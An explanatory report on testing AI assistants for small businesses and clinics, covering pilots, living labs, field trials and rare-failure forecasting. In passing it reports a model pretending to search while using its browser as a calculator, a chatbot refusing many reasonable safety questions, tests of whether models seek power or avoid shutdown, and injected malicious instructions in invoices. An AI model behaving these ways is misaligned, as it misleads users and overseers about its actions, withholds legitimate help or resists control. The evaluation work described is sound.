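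Balendran and colleagues recommend a similar spread for medical AI, with data from different institutions, clinical environments and times. Timing matters for small firms too. For example, a short pilot that starts in March will not show how a florist's AI assistant performs during the Valentine's Day rush.

However, a pilot chosen for variety gives a distorted failure rate. One firm with the old calendar makes up 5% of a 20-firm pilot, while such firms make up 1% of the group. The provider can correct for this by weighting each firm's results according to how many firms resemble it. Another option, which WHO describes for malaria drugs, is to select health facilities that represent the whole country and include every patient who receives the drug there. This suits a programme meant mainly to measure a rate, but it may leave out the rare set-ups.

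The provider also has to know which differences matter. A questionnaire about calendars and languages would not have revealed the token behind the deletion at PocketOS. Including a few randomly chosen firms gives only weak protection against such surprises, so the provider still needs to watch the remaining firms after launch.

### Forecasting rare failures before release

Observing use reveals a failure only after it has happened, so waiting for three cases means at least three customers have had a bad answer. Some researchers therefore try to forecast rare failures from pre-release tests.

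A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but a test that asks each question once records only whether the model failed on that attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead estimate the probability that each question leads to a bad answer, even when that probability is tiny. If these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure in *n* questions is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). When all the probabilities are equal, this is the same as the formula for the 200 firms.

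Much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of questions usually contains worse ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate how much worse. A forecast for 100,000 questions from 1,000 test questions takes four steps:

1. Estimate the probability *p* of a bad answer for each test question.
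2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. If the scores have what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, the points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions.

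The researchers tested this on machine-written questions asking for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 questions, the figure was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

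These are good results for such a hard problem, but a tenfold error is large when planning a pilot. If a failure is ten times rarer than forecast, the invented group needs 380 working days to find it instead of 38.

In another experiment, closer to small-business use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical assistance. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open conversation.

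All of these forecasts assume that the test questions and the real ones contain the same kinds of questions in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the effect of increasing the number of questions. The assumption is necessary because the line describes the worst cases within one mix of questions. If no test question involves the old calendar program, the ten highest scores will not reflect its date error, and extending the line will not reveal it. The researchers suggest drawing test questions from past use or from a small trial release. A provider that did this would again need a varied set of firms.

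*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method for estimating the probabilities with fewer samples. The method alters a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collects answers from the altered version, and corrects for the change. For example, if the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimates match those from repeatedly questioning the original model, but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires access to the model's internal weights, which a software firm that rents its model from a large laboratory usually does not have.

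Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewordings. Customers word their questions differently, so a test that uses only one wording may badly underestimate the risk.

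OpenAI reduces the mismatch between tests and real use by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and counted the failures. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

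For GPT-5.4, however, the method worked about as well overall as assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A small firm's real environment includes its calendar and price list, so a provider would have to reproduce those well in the simulation.

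Rare events are also hard to catch. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could be confident of finding only kinds that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the invented group, a failure in 1 of 200,000 conversations would still happen about ten times a year.

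The main experiments left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which software firms use to build their own products on a model. A hairdresser's booking assistant would probably have been excluded. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally cannot get private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

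The provider of the invented group's assistant could do something similar on a smaller scale. The 200 firms have 2 million conversations a year. With the firms' permission, the provider could replay a few thousand of these, drawn from every known set-up, whenever it changes the model. This might catch a new version that grants refunds too freely, but not a fault in a calendar program that no firm has connected yet or a caseworker who sends a draft without reading it, because neither appears in the old transcripts.

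## Running supervised pilots and living labs

In a supervised pilot, a few firms use the AI tool in their own work for a limited time while researchers or the provider's staff watch. The observers can see what old transcripts leave out, such as a receptionist sending a draft without reading it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Reality Check* about field tests, in which ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks while researchers record what happens. These tests can focus on how people behave when they use AI in a particular setting, whereas benchmarks focus on the model.

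A pilot covers too little use to measure how often a rare failure occurs, but it is better at finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

### How to run a pilot

Suppose the provider of the invented group's assistant wants to try a new booking feature in 20 of the 200 firms, with a four-week baseline followed by ten weeks of use. All the figures are illustrative.

The provider first recruits firms with varied set-ups and records which firms declined and why. If every firm without an employee who is good with computers declines, the results will not apply to such firms. The provider also agrees with each owner what it will record, who may read the records and who pays for the staff's time. Filling in research forms should not disrupt the firm's work, for example by making a dental practice cancel appointments.

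During the four-week baseline, before anyone switches the feature on, each firm counts the events that the assistant might change, such as wrong bookings, complaints and refunds. Suppose a dental practice has six wrong bookings in the baseline and nine in the first four weeks with the assistant. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about 60% of the time. If all 20 firms had the same figures, the totals would be 120 and 180, and chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But the second month may have been busier. To rule that out, the provider needs a comparison group of firms without the feature, as in a randomised trial.

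Staff then use the assistant for real work with real customers, because invented exercises would leave out the awkward cases, such as a mother who books for two children with the same initials. The provider can limit the damage by adding powers gradually. In the first two weeks the assistant might only suggest bookings for a receptionist to confirm, and later it could make bookings itself but not cancel them. Google and the Singapore government took a related approach when they tried out AI agents that operate a computer. They chose three uses with different levels of risk and worked on them together for about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*.

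For each conversation, the log should contain the customer's question, the assistant's answer, the software version and what the staff did next. The last item matters most in a pilot, because the same wrong draft is a near miss if a receptionist corrects it and may be an incident if she sends it unchanged.

Logs do not show why people acted as they did, so somebody has to visit. An observer who spends half a day beside the front desk may find that staff paste customer records into a personal AI account because the official assistant is slow. In interviews, it helps to ask about particular events, because "When did you last change a reply, and why?" will usually produce more information than "Are you happy with the assistant?"

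The provider should write the stopping rules before the pilot starts, when nobody has a result to defend. Some events justify stopping after a single case, such as a missed gas leak or a patient's details sent to a stranger. For common errors, the baseline helps to set a limit. The dental practice averages 1.5 wrong bookings a week, so it would reach a limit of three in a week about one week in five even if the assistant changed nothing. It would reach a limit of six by chance about once in 220 weeks, or roughly once in a ten-week pilot at 20 such practices. The rules should also say whether the feature stops at one firm or at all of them, and any receptionist should be able to switch it off without asking the owner.

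The debrief works best within a week or two, while people still remember details. Staff and researchers go through the near misses together, and the researchers ask which problems staff solved without telling anyone. The firms learn what went wrong elsewhere, and any customers who received wrong information get a correction. Before deciding whether to launch, the provider lists everything the pilot firms had that ordinary customers will not.

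### How pilots mislead

Firms that volunteer for a pilot tend to be keen on the product or unusually well organised. In a hypothetical example, 200 firms use an AI assistant that gets 1 reply in 500 wrong, and staff approve each reply before customers see it. Staff catch 90% of the wrong replies at the 40 firms that volunteer, but only half at the other 160. Customers of the volunteer firms therefore get 1 wrong reply in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 1,200 across all 200 firms. A pilot at the volunteer firms alone would underestimate the problem by a factor of about four, even if the provider ran it carefully. Paying reluctant firms to take part may reduce this bias, and comparing the volunteers with the firms that declined also helps.

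Extra support has a similar effect. During a pilot, an engineer may connect the calendar, tidy the price list and answer the phone within minutes. Once the engineer leaves, the price list goes out of date again. The provider can record each of these repairs as a near miss, since an ordinary customer might not have noticed the fault. It can also withdraw the extra help for the last four of the ten weeks and see whether errors rise.

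A pilot may also end before problems begin. People tend to check a new tool carefully and then relax once it has been right for a month. Later software changes can also introduce problems. A three-month pilot of Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, would probably have produced good results and ended before the software changed, so those results would not have applied to the later version.

Staff may also behave differently when someone is watching. A receptionist with a researcher beside her is likely to read each draft to the end. Comparing logs from days with and without a researcher present can partly check for this. If staff correct 12% of drafts on days with a researcher and 4% on other days, the 4% is the better guide to ordinary use, assuming the work was similar. It may still be too high, because staff also know about the log.

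Three of these four problems make a tool look safer in a pilot than it will be later. The fourth, short duration, can also do this, but it can instead make the tool look less safe, because beginners make mistakes that they later learn to avoid. A failure in a well-supported pilot is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety.

### What living labs add

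In a living lab, organisations and researchers work together over a long period to test products in the organisations' daily work. The users help to design the tests. A food bank's volunteers, for example, may know that several families often share one phone, and can suggest checking whether an AI assistant mixes up their records. Because the arrangement lasts, researchers can return after the novelty has worn off and test each new version at the same organisations. The drawback is that after two years of testing, these organisations may have become far better at spotting errors than the average customer.

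Several projects bring researchers into small firms in this way, though mainly to help the firms adopt new technology. In a Dutch pilot, students, lecturers and AI experts work on small businesses' practical problems, while researchers follow the work to learn what succeeds and where companies get stuck, according to D-ITP's *AI in Your Business shows how student teams help make AI applicable* (2026). A Finnish project helped small firms find possible uses for AI. Jafarzadeh, Vähämäki and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting SME companies in mapping out AI potential*, identify two central problems: understanding what AI could do for the business, and making the firm's data and way of working clear to AI experts. The second problem would also hamper anyone looking for harm. For example, an outsider who does not know that the real price list is in the owner's email cannot tell that a quote is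 wrong.

ScanBalt's *Pilot Testing* evaluates 14 partnerships in the Baltic Sea region, each between a small or medium-sized firm and a living lab in another country. Each partnership received €5,000 to test a health product or service. The evaluation covers how the partners found each other and agreed terms, how the work went, and what prospects it created. These topics suit an evaluation of a testing service, but they do not show how many product faults the labs would have caught.

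None of these projects was designed to measure how well a living lab detects harm, so the case for using one to do so rests mostly on reasoning. A lab could produce some evidence by planting harmless faults, with the owners' prior agreement, and counting how many the staff report. If the assistant gave the wrong opening hours ten times and staff reported three, this would show that the lab was missing most errors of that kind.

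### Scripted tests and field tests in NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has compared ways of testing the same applications in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the first pilot, ARIA 0.1, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without revealing spoilers, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a journey. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, spoilers represented confidential information, and invented landmarks represented confident false statements.

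NIST tested the applications in three ways. In scripted tests, it sent each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming event, which ran in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. In field testing, people used an application for an ordinary purpose, such as finding a recipe, until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

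Seven trained annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST combined their judgements with the answers of the red teamers and field testers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The scores concern validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application did its job properly. The full report (NIST, 2025) gives example scores for three applications. The last two columns of the table split the field-test score into its two halves.

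| Application and task | Scripted tests | Red teaming | Field tests | Field tests, annotators only | Field tests, testers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, journeys | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because their tasks differ. But within each row, ordinary use looks worse than the scripted test for A and B, and much better for C. The scores do not all combine the same questions, which could have produced these differences, but averaging only the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test gives the same pattern. A's score rises from 0.72 in the scripted test to 2.13 in the field, and C's falls from 6.30 to 2.84.

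*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for why application C scored higher in scripted tests than in field use. The users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning. The first can explain only part of the gap, since annotators also scored the field conversations much lower than the scripted ones. The third is plausible because the script's eight prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores came from small samples.

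The gap between testers and annotators is just as important for anyone planning a pilot. In the field tests of A and C, the testers saw less risk than the annotators who read the same kind of conversation. Testers of B saw more risk than the annotators, but they were less concerned about spoilers. The typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any, giving a risk score of 0, while the annotators' score for broken rules was 3.26. The two measures differ slightly, because NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a broken rule. Still, a clinic that relied on interviews with satisfied staff could easily miss faults that a second reader would find in the log.

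The annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgements (15%). Where they did decide, they found a violation in 29% of cases. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST describes as calibrated, the figure was 18%. The sets differ in size, so the drop does not directly measure disagreement, but the count of failures seems to depend a good deal on how annotators apply the question. A pilot can reduce this problem by first having two people judge the same 50 conversations and discuss every case on which they differ.

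The results are too limited to show which kind of test is more accurate. The scores include the views of only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and Greenberg and colleagues had no measure of statistical uncertainty, which is why they refuse to rank the models. The field tests were also artificial, and NIST's plan for the programme describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers received instructions that began with "Suppose" and reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Wrong answers had no practical consequences for them, and no application had access to a firm's calendar or customer records.

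Kennedy and colleagues argue that public red teaming can help small and medium-sized companies meet responsibilities for AI that they otherwise could not. This is plausible for a small provider, but hundreds of strangers trying to break a ready-made assistant would reveal little to a hairdresser who bought it about how her own staff use it.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications that organisations had already built into their work. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, launched the pilot in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.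 The foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of these were trial versions or open only to a limited group.

The applications included customer-service chatbots, a tool for screening job candidates and a program that summarised medical reports. Most served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the organisations were most concerned with accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and unsafe content. The testers rarely found ready-made test questions useful, so they usually wrote new ones for each application. They judged the answers with human reviewers, other language models or both.

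AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes a test of an insurer's public chatbot for road safety advice. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's answers, not the model or the passages it retrieved. The firm generated questions from the 200-page document behind the chatbot, added others about safe driving that the document might not cover, and tried to provoke harmful replies. It found that the chatbot often made up facts. The chatbot also refused many reasonable questions about safety, and many apparent errors in the accuracy scores were refusals. Because the testers couldn't see the retrieved passages, they found it slow and difficult to work out why the chatbot failed.

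This test took about eight hours of the insurer's time and 38 hours of the testers' time, plus less than £1,000 for the use of commercial models. Many small firms could spare eight hours, but the rest of the work requires specialists, and Verify AI also used its own computers and software.

In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Each test lasts up to three months and does not lead to regulatory approval, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the programme's latest round had 13. The applications include a legal research tool, a chatbot for children's emotional support and an accounting service, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and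 ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

Earlybird, an accounting service, uses AI agents to read invoices and match them with bank payments. *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes a test with about 100 documents, some of which the testers had blurred or rotated to imitate bad phone photos. The agents read and matched the documents reliably. When testers hid malicious instructions in a document, the effects did not spread to later work. The testers were more cautious about the agents' memory, which the agents use to apply past decisions to new transactions, and recommended extra checks and human review. Earlybird spent three days on the exercise and the testers spent 25 days.

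The case study gives no error rates, and the test covered only 100 documents. By the rule of three, even a test with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, which could mean six wrong entries a month for a shop with 200 monthly invoices. The test also ran on a separate copy of the system, so it could not show whether a busy shopkeeper would check the payments that the agents marked for review.

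It is unclear how many of the participants were small, because the foundation's lists give names and uses but no staff numbers. The participants include large organisations such as Changi General Hospital and young software companies. Even a small company in the programme usually built or runs the application, and has more technical knowledge than the shops and clinics that might buy it.

Cost is likely to keep many small organisations away. AI Verify Foundation charges nothing for advice and introductions, but the testing firm may charge a fee. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) mentions plans to cover part of that fee, on conditions that include testing in Singapore. At an illustrative £800 a day, the 25 days that Earlybird's testers spent would cost £20,000. That is too much for most ten-person firms, but a provider could spread it across 200 customers at £100 each.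 In the foundation's *AI Assurance*, a participant from the testing firm PRISM Eval complains about the cost and complexity of testing and calls for wider access, including for small firms.

Participants describe their methods and lessons publicly, but the detailed results stay with the tester and the organisation whose application it tested. This probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also means another customer of the same provider may never hear about a fault the testers found.

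The Singapore pilot was mostly a series of expert tests, not a pilot of the kind described above. Specialists examined applications that were in use, but their published methods mainly used prepared questions and documents, and they did not follow staff through a working week. The programme is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a finished application within weeks, but it shows much less about what people do with a faulty answer.

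### EU rules for tests with real people

In the EU, a provider must follow special rules to test a high-risk AI system on real people before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but an ordinary booking assistant would not normally count as one. A clinic that tries out a product it has already bought is a deployer, so it must follow the rules for deployers and for personal data instead.

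The EU AI Act's *Article 60* requires the provider to write a test plan, send it to the national authority that supervises the product, and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, though the provider can extend it by up to another six months after giving notice. The provider can run the test alone or with future deployers, and a small firm would normally take part as a future deployer.

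The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires people to give informed consent before they take part in a test. The provider must explain how to have the system's decision reversed or ignored, keep a dated record of the consent, and give the person a copy. Under *Article 60*, participants may leave at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted, and the authorities may inspect the test without warning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes the text of both articles.

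The European Union amended these rules in 2026. Article 60 already covered the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and now also covers AI in certain regulated products. The changes to real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The main obligations for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

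A regulatory sandbox is a more closely supervised alternative. The provider and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The plan can include tests in real conditions. Under the amended Article 57, every member state must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The EU's AI Office may open another for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It must give priority to SMEs, including start-ups, and to companies slightly above the SME limit.

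This priority mainly helps small companies that build AI. A law practice with six staff benefits only indirectly, if its software provider goes through a sandbox and includes similar practices in the test. The requirement for such a sandbox also does not guarantee that its tests will find much, because keen volunteers and extra support can distort the results of a supervised test, as they can in any other pilot.

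Asking for consent can make some of these problems worse, because it limits the test to willing people and reminds them that somebody is watching. Consent is still necessary when a wrong decision could lead to someone losing their job. The harder problem in a very small firm is that staff may not be free to refuse once the owner has agreed. The provider can make refusal easier by asking each employee privately and arranging the work so that the owner does not find out who declined.

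## Randomised trials in small firms and clinics

If a café's profit falls after its owner follows an AI assistant's pricing advice, she cannot tell from her accounts whether the advice caused the fall, because they do not show what she would have earned without it.

A randomised trial estimates how firms using the tool would have done without it. Researchers choose by lot which firms get the tool, and the others form the control group. If the groups are large enough, outside changes such as higher rents and new rivals affect both about equally, so any difference between the groups' results is probably due to the tool.

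Without a control group, a study can greatly overestimate the benefit of an AI tool. In an experiment in Kenya in 2023, average monthly profit among business owners with an AI adviser rose by 37%, from about 19,000 to 26,000 shillings. The appendix to *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, shows that profit also rose by 28% among owners without the adviser. Overall, the difference between the two groups' results was small enough that chance could explain it. Although average profit rose, the adviser seems to have harmed owners whose businesses were already weak.

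### An AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

The researchers recruited small-business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The 640 who took part ran businesses such as farms, food stalls and clothing shops. The typical owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year.

After surveying the owners' income three times, the researchers randomly gave 322 owners access to an assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was set up to answer business questions with three to five suggestions. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, so the guides served as a placebo. Because both groups got something meant to help, they had similar reasons to report good news. The researchers surveyed the owners about recent sales and profits four more times over the next two months, and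 97% completed all four surveys.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into one index of business performance and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much firms differ. On average, the assistant raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the true effect may well be zero.

The researchers then split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. In the weaker half, the assistant lowered the index by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.15), equivalent to a drop of nearly 10% in revenue or profit. In the stronger half, it raised the index by 0.19, or about 15%, but the interval (−0.02 to 0.38) includes zero, so the evidence of benefit is weaker than the evidence of harm.

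The conversations do not explain the split. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. When describing changes to their business, 41% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the assistant, but the assistant did not raise the share among stronger owners.

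Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign which advice each owner followed.

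Reading the conversations would not have revealed the harm. One milk seller in the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, selling smaller quantities and offering bulk discounts. A reviewer would probably have rated this advice good. The seller later wrote that customers disliked the new dairy products the assistant had suggested. This could be a sign of harm, but new products also fail in shops that have never used AI.

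Two people read all 4,810 of the owners' messages to sort them for analysis. In the 2024 draft, the researchers concluded from the conversations that weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems. They dropped this explanation from the published version. The estimated harm barely changed, because it came from comparing incomes.

The harm occurred even though the researchers had warned owners at the start that the assistant's advice could be wrong and that they should think carefully before acting on it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help owners use such advice better.

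### Doubts about the Kenyan result

Subgroup results deserve suspicion, because anyone who splits the data in enough ways will find a difference by chance. The researchers had registered in advance that they would split the data by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and that difference remained after they corrected for testing three splits.

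Owners reported their own income, and some may have kept poor accounts. Random errors would mostly make the results less precise. The assistant could have produced this pattern falsely only by making weaker owners report too little income and stronger owners too much. For example, talking about costs might have reminded struggling owners of expenses they used to forget. Survey answers alone cannot rule this out, but a real effect seems more likely.

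Two months is also a short time. Advertising costs money at once and may bring in customers later, so some of the losses may have been temporary.

The age of the model is a bigger problem, because GPT-4 is far behind the models small firms can use now. A newer assistant might ask about an owner's margins before it suggests a discount, but the owner still has to choose among its suggestions. Only a new trial can show whether a better model would reduce the harm or make poor suggestions more persuasive.

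Several trials are under way, but those most similar to the Kenyan experiment have not published results. Anderson (2026) registered *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, which follows the sales and profits of 332 small-business owners until the end of 2027. In Tanzania, researchers are testing a voice assistant for self-employed people and treat its effect on income as exploratory (AEA RCT Registry, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, 2026). J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a planned pilot in Pakistan with 200 women in four groups of 50.

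A different experiment, with 515 startups, does have results, which Buteau summarises as evidence that firms gain from AI when they learn where to reorganise work around it, not from access alone. This fits the Kenyan finding, but the experiment does not show whether a current model would still harm a struggling shopkeeper.

### Two studies of AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal, which means a possible serious error, but they may overrule it.

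Two studies in 2025 tested the tool with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One assessed the quality of care, and the other followed what happened to patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April. Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

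However, the doctors could judge only what the clinicians had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. Two doctors who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

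Patients who had received unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only suitable medicine (7.9% against 12.3%). A clinic that judged AI tools by how many patients went elsewhere might therefore favour a tool that led to unnecessary prescriptions.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, so all of an officer's patients were in the same group. Of the 103 officers, 52 got the tool.

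The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

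The adjustment matters because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. It would therefore be wrong to read the difference between 2.2% and 2.0% as a sign of harm.

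In the trial, expert doctors also reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly when the officer had the tool. But checks on particular treatments, such as the correct use of antibiotics, found no clear difference.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that better decisions might not change patients' results much because many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment (NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026).

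### How the Penda studies watched for harm

The earlier study relied mainly on Penda's existing safety reports, which any staff member can file after harm or a near miss. Staff filed 12 reports in ten weeks, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Penda's quality team reviewed each report and found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm.

The tool also ran in the control group with its alerts hidden, so the reviewers could see what it would have advised. One patient died in each group. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several hidden red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. This happened early on, when the screen did not reliably show red alerts, so the clinician may never have seen them. Someone who checked only the tool's advice would have judged it correct and missed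 the display fault.

But staff can report only what they notice, and a patient who gets worse at home may never contact the clinic again. Seven reports in one group and five in the other are also far too few for a comparison.

Agweyu and colleagues had research assistants telephone patients on days 3 and 14 instead of waiting for staff to report problems. Neither the assistants nor the doctors who then decided which events counted as treatment failures knew which group a patient was in. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

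This approach found 33 serious events, including six deaths, and the reviewers linked none of them to the tool. In a later comparison, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group had died or gone to hospital.

The trial was still too small to exclude rare harm. No serious event was linked to the tool among 4,693 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600 on the rate of such events. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so this result is compatible with up to about 250 serious events a year. Agweyu and colleagues caution that finding no difference in rare events does not show that care with the tool is equally safe.

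### How many firms or patients a trial needs

A trial needs enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. Let *d* be the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *n* the number of firms in each group. The difference between the two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2/*n*) in the same units.

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to

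*n* = 15.7/*d*² per group.

A trial with 320 firms per group, about as many as in the Kenyan sample, can detect effects as small as 0.22 standard deviations. With 160 per group, as in each half of that sample, the minimum is 0.31. The Tanzanian researchers calculated similar minimums of 0.23 for 300 people per group and 0.32 for 150.

These effects are large for a small business. Monthly profits in the Kenyan control group varied so much that 0.22 standard deviations equalled about 24% of the average profit. The table uses that variation for the profit rows and the formula above for every row.

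| Difference to detect | *d* | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit 50% higher or lower | 0.46 | 74 firms |
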